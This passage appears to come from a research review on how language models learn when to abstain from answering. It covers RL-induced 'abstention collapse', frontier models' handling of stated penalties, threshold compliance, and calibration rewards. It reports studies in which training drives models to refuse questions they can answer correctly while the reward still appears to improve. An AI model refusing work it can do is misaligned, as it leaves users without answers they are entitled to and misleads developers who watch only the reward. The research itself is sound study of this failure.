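- The questions share a gate that depends on a bounded signal, so the model cannot easily separate the ones it should answer.
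- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

Under further technical assumptions, the average reward rises towards 0, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stops answering. The model may eventually start answering again, but this can take an extremely long time. A KL penalty with its two distributions swapped would prevent total collapse, because the penalty grows without limit as the model stops answering, but standard RLHF does not use that version.

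### How GRPO can change the threshold

GRPO's standardisation adds another problem once answers have become rare. If a group of $G$ replies contains one answer and $G-1$ abstentions, the answer's value is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is correct and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong. With eight replies, this is +2.65 or −2.65, whether a wrong answer costs 1 point or 9. The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to

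$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above 1/2. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only above 90%. A question it gets right 60% of the time would lose 3 points per answer on average, yet GRPO makes answering it more probable.

Che and colleagues show that this happens only when the model answers much less often than once per group. As answers become more common, groups contain several of them and the size of the penalty matters again. When the model's chance of being correct is between 1/2 and the intended threshold, its answer rate settles on the order of $1/G$, so the group size determines how often it answers when it should abstain. With a penalty of 1, as in TruthRL, the intended threshold is already 1/2, so nothing changes.

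### Models that stop answering questions they can solve

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to start with one of two words, which committed it to answering or refusing. Instead of GRPO, they used RLOO, a similar method that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't standardise the result.

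The next test used 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. The median probability that the model would answer one fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. All three training runs gave this result.

In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so losses on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed model's reward signal was 0 and the KL penalty's pull on the gate was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$, as the proof predicts.

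In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed to answering almost nothing within ten updates, although it had started by answering only about half of the easy questions. It stayed that way for roughly 6,000 updates, then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0 and its mean was 0.65.

These runs are strong evidence that a model can lose the behaviour while keeping the knowledge. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose questions to produce a collapse and restricted the first word. They also did not test refusals in free text. The theorem does not cover a standard transformer, which uses the same weights for the decision and the answer.

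Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering everything did not lose points on its training questions, but this may not be the whole reason. Without retrieval, Wei and colleagues' original models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the test questions, yet Llama still answered about half of them after training with the ternary reward. If the training questions were as hard, answering everything would have lost points on average, and training still did not cause a collapse. Perhaps whether Llama answered depended on the question in a more complex way than the theorem allows.

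The condition also helps interpret Granite's total abstention on medical questions at the highest abstention reward. At that reward, answering every question would have earned less than abstaining, as the proof requires. But answering still had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 65%, and the copy trained with a reward of 0 had been right on about 70% of the questions it chose to answer. Continuing to answer those questions would probably have earned slightly more than abstaining. This suggests a collapse, although the test was small.

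### Frontier models and stated penalties

A model may also abstain at a reasonable rate but fail to adjust when the stakes change. Kalai and colleagues tested this in their *Nature* article by stating the scoring rule alongside each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

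The paper also tests a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

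Stating the rule helped every model, and the consistency check helped further. The check relies only on the model's own answers, so the models had some information about their errors that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

Another result in the article suggests that a model can follow a simple instruction about whether to abstain. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions when the prompt stated no rule, and on 1.5% when it said to make a best guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. Without the instruction, the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

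### Abstaining without following the threshold

The frontier models' negative scores could mean that they overestimated their chances of being right or that they failed to apply the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from four model families, each tested after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and at final release. Moon asked 500 factual questions using Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives abstention rates in per cent.

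| | No line: no rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With line: no rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final release | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but this cannot fully explain the result, because Phi-4's abstention had plenty of room and rose by only about three points. Without the line, average abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose.

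Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right should not do this. It happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for a single checkpoint. Under a stricter definition of abstaining, however, the rate was at most 2.3% outside the OLMo 3 family.

Moon then stated the probability that the model's answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, which removed the need for self-knowledge. If the stated probability was 0.7, for instance, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained no actual question. Some checkpoints still gave considerable weight to their own assessment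 of the answer, so the test doesn't completely rule out the influence of self-knowledge. But poor self-knowledge alone would not make a model ignore a threshold when the prompt states the probability.

Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on this test, yet how often they abstained on ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold. Comparing two stated numbers evidently takes a different skill from comparing a threshold with the model's own confidence.

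### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the final release of OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds by supervised fine-tuning. To build the training data, Moon took the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer was true and *recalibrated* it, or rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. The model was then trained to answer if this probability exceeded the threshold, set at 0.5 or 0.9, and to abstain otherwise.

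The trained model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, it answered 17%, when it should have answered more than at 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. The model had learned something closer to a response to particular wordings than to a general rule.

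Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training. It still answered 93% when asked to be brief. After training on only two thresholds, Qwen2.5-7B did better than OLMo and beat constant abstention at 0.75, which was not one of the two. These follow-up results, each from one training run, suggest that the original failure was partly due to the training data and the choice of model.

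### Overconfidence after preference optimisation

Earlier training may make a model's confidence harder to use. Moon compared the probability each model gave its chosen option with how often that option was right, using 500 multiple-choice questions. The gap between the two grew in all four model families from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

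Most of this looks like *sharpening*, in which all the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 but stay in much the same order. Rescaling them with a single number removed nearly all of the added error, and the models remained about as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Preference optimisation therefore seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without making it much less informative. The models' scores under the stated rule improved in all four families, so it did not make them worse at abstaining. The comparison does not show which part of the preference training caused the change, and it covers only multiple-choice questions.

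### Rewarding an honest confidence report

One way to avoid these problems is to leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program withholds answers whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

This requires a reward based on a *proper scoring rule*, under which no stated probability scores better on average than the true one. A common example is the *Brier score*, $(c - Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.24, while claiming certainty gives 0.40.

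The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the model does best by reporting $c = q$, which gives an average reward of $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This increases with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

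The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained without a KL penalty on HotpotQA questions that came with documents. Some of the documents containing the answer were missing, so the model could not always find it. The table compares this reward with binary grading. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. *Ranking* is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The other tests are six datasets on different subjects, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

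| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward made the confidence reports far more useful, with almost no loss of accuracy. After binary training, reported confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The improvement carried over to new subjects. But an average error of 0.21 is still large, and a ranking score of 0.68 means that many wrong answers get more confidence than right ones.

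The method of Damani and colleagues also avoids the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, because the model always answers and so no gate can close. The signal that corrects the reported confidence $c$ is $2(q - c)$, which shrinks only as $c$ becomes accurate. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because with equal weights the incentive to improve disappears when both $q$ and $c$ are 0.

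They tried this on the same mixture of questions that had made their models stop answering, with double weight on correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model then answered 98% of questions at the intended threshold, with 94% accuracy. The smaller model also improved, but less. A probe supplied the confidence, so these runs do not show that a model would report it equally well in words. Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 to state its confidence by supervised fine-tuning, but this mostly failed, and two of the three copies gave 29% for nearly every answer. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

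### Which failures point to a capacity limit

Once training included examples, Granite began to abstain on mathematics questions, and did so more accurately than chance, so its earlier failure to abstain is not evidence of a capacity limit. Collapse is not evidence of one either, because Che and colleagues' models could still produce the answers to questions they abstained on, and the control run kept giving those answers. In both cases a reasonable reward failed because of how training used it.

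Ignoring a stated threshold shows a limit on what the model can do, but not one that the capacity explanation describes. When Moon told the model the probability, the model did not need to store or recall anything or estimate its own reliability. It had not learned to apply the rule, and the results with four thresholds suggest that training can partly fix this.

The best evidence of poor self-knowledge in these experiments is the shortfall that remains when a program applies the threshold. Moon withheld every answer for which the model's recalibrated confidence fell below the threshold, then compared the resulting score with what the same model would earn if it gave all its right answers and withheld all its wrong ones. The table shows averages over the 12 checkpoints, where a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold.

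| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Gain over always abstaining | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the models' own judgement captured more than a third of the possible gain. At 0.9 it captured almost none. The models could answer between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly, but they could rarely identify an answer that was at least 90% likely to be right. Their judgement also did not transfer reliably between subjects. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the result at 0.75 was worse than always abstaining.

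The program made the decision, so a reward for guessing, a closed gate or a misunderstood threshold cannot explain this shortfall. The shortfall may still overstate the limit, because Moon used only one measure of confidence. A probe or a comparison of repeated answers might have identified more of the correct answers.
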